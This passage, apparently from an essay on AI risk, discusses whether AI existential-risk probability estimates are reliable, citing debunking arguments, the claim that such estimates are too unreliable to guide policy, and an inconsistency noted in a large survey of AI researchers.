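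Kahane likewise notes that there can be debunking explanations for both sides of a dispute. If these succeed against both groups, we should give little weight to either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate and judge the arguments directly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's biases. It observes that if its two writers announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously.

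The objection applies to both high and low estimates. Dickens, who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, found an inconsistency in the large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. As he reads the questions, respondents gave a higher probability to humanity being destroyed or disempowered because it couldn't control AI than to AI causing the same outcome for any reason. The first probability can't be higher, because the second includes the first.
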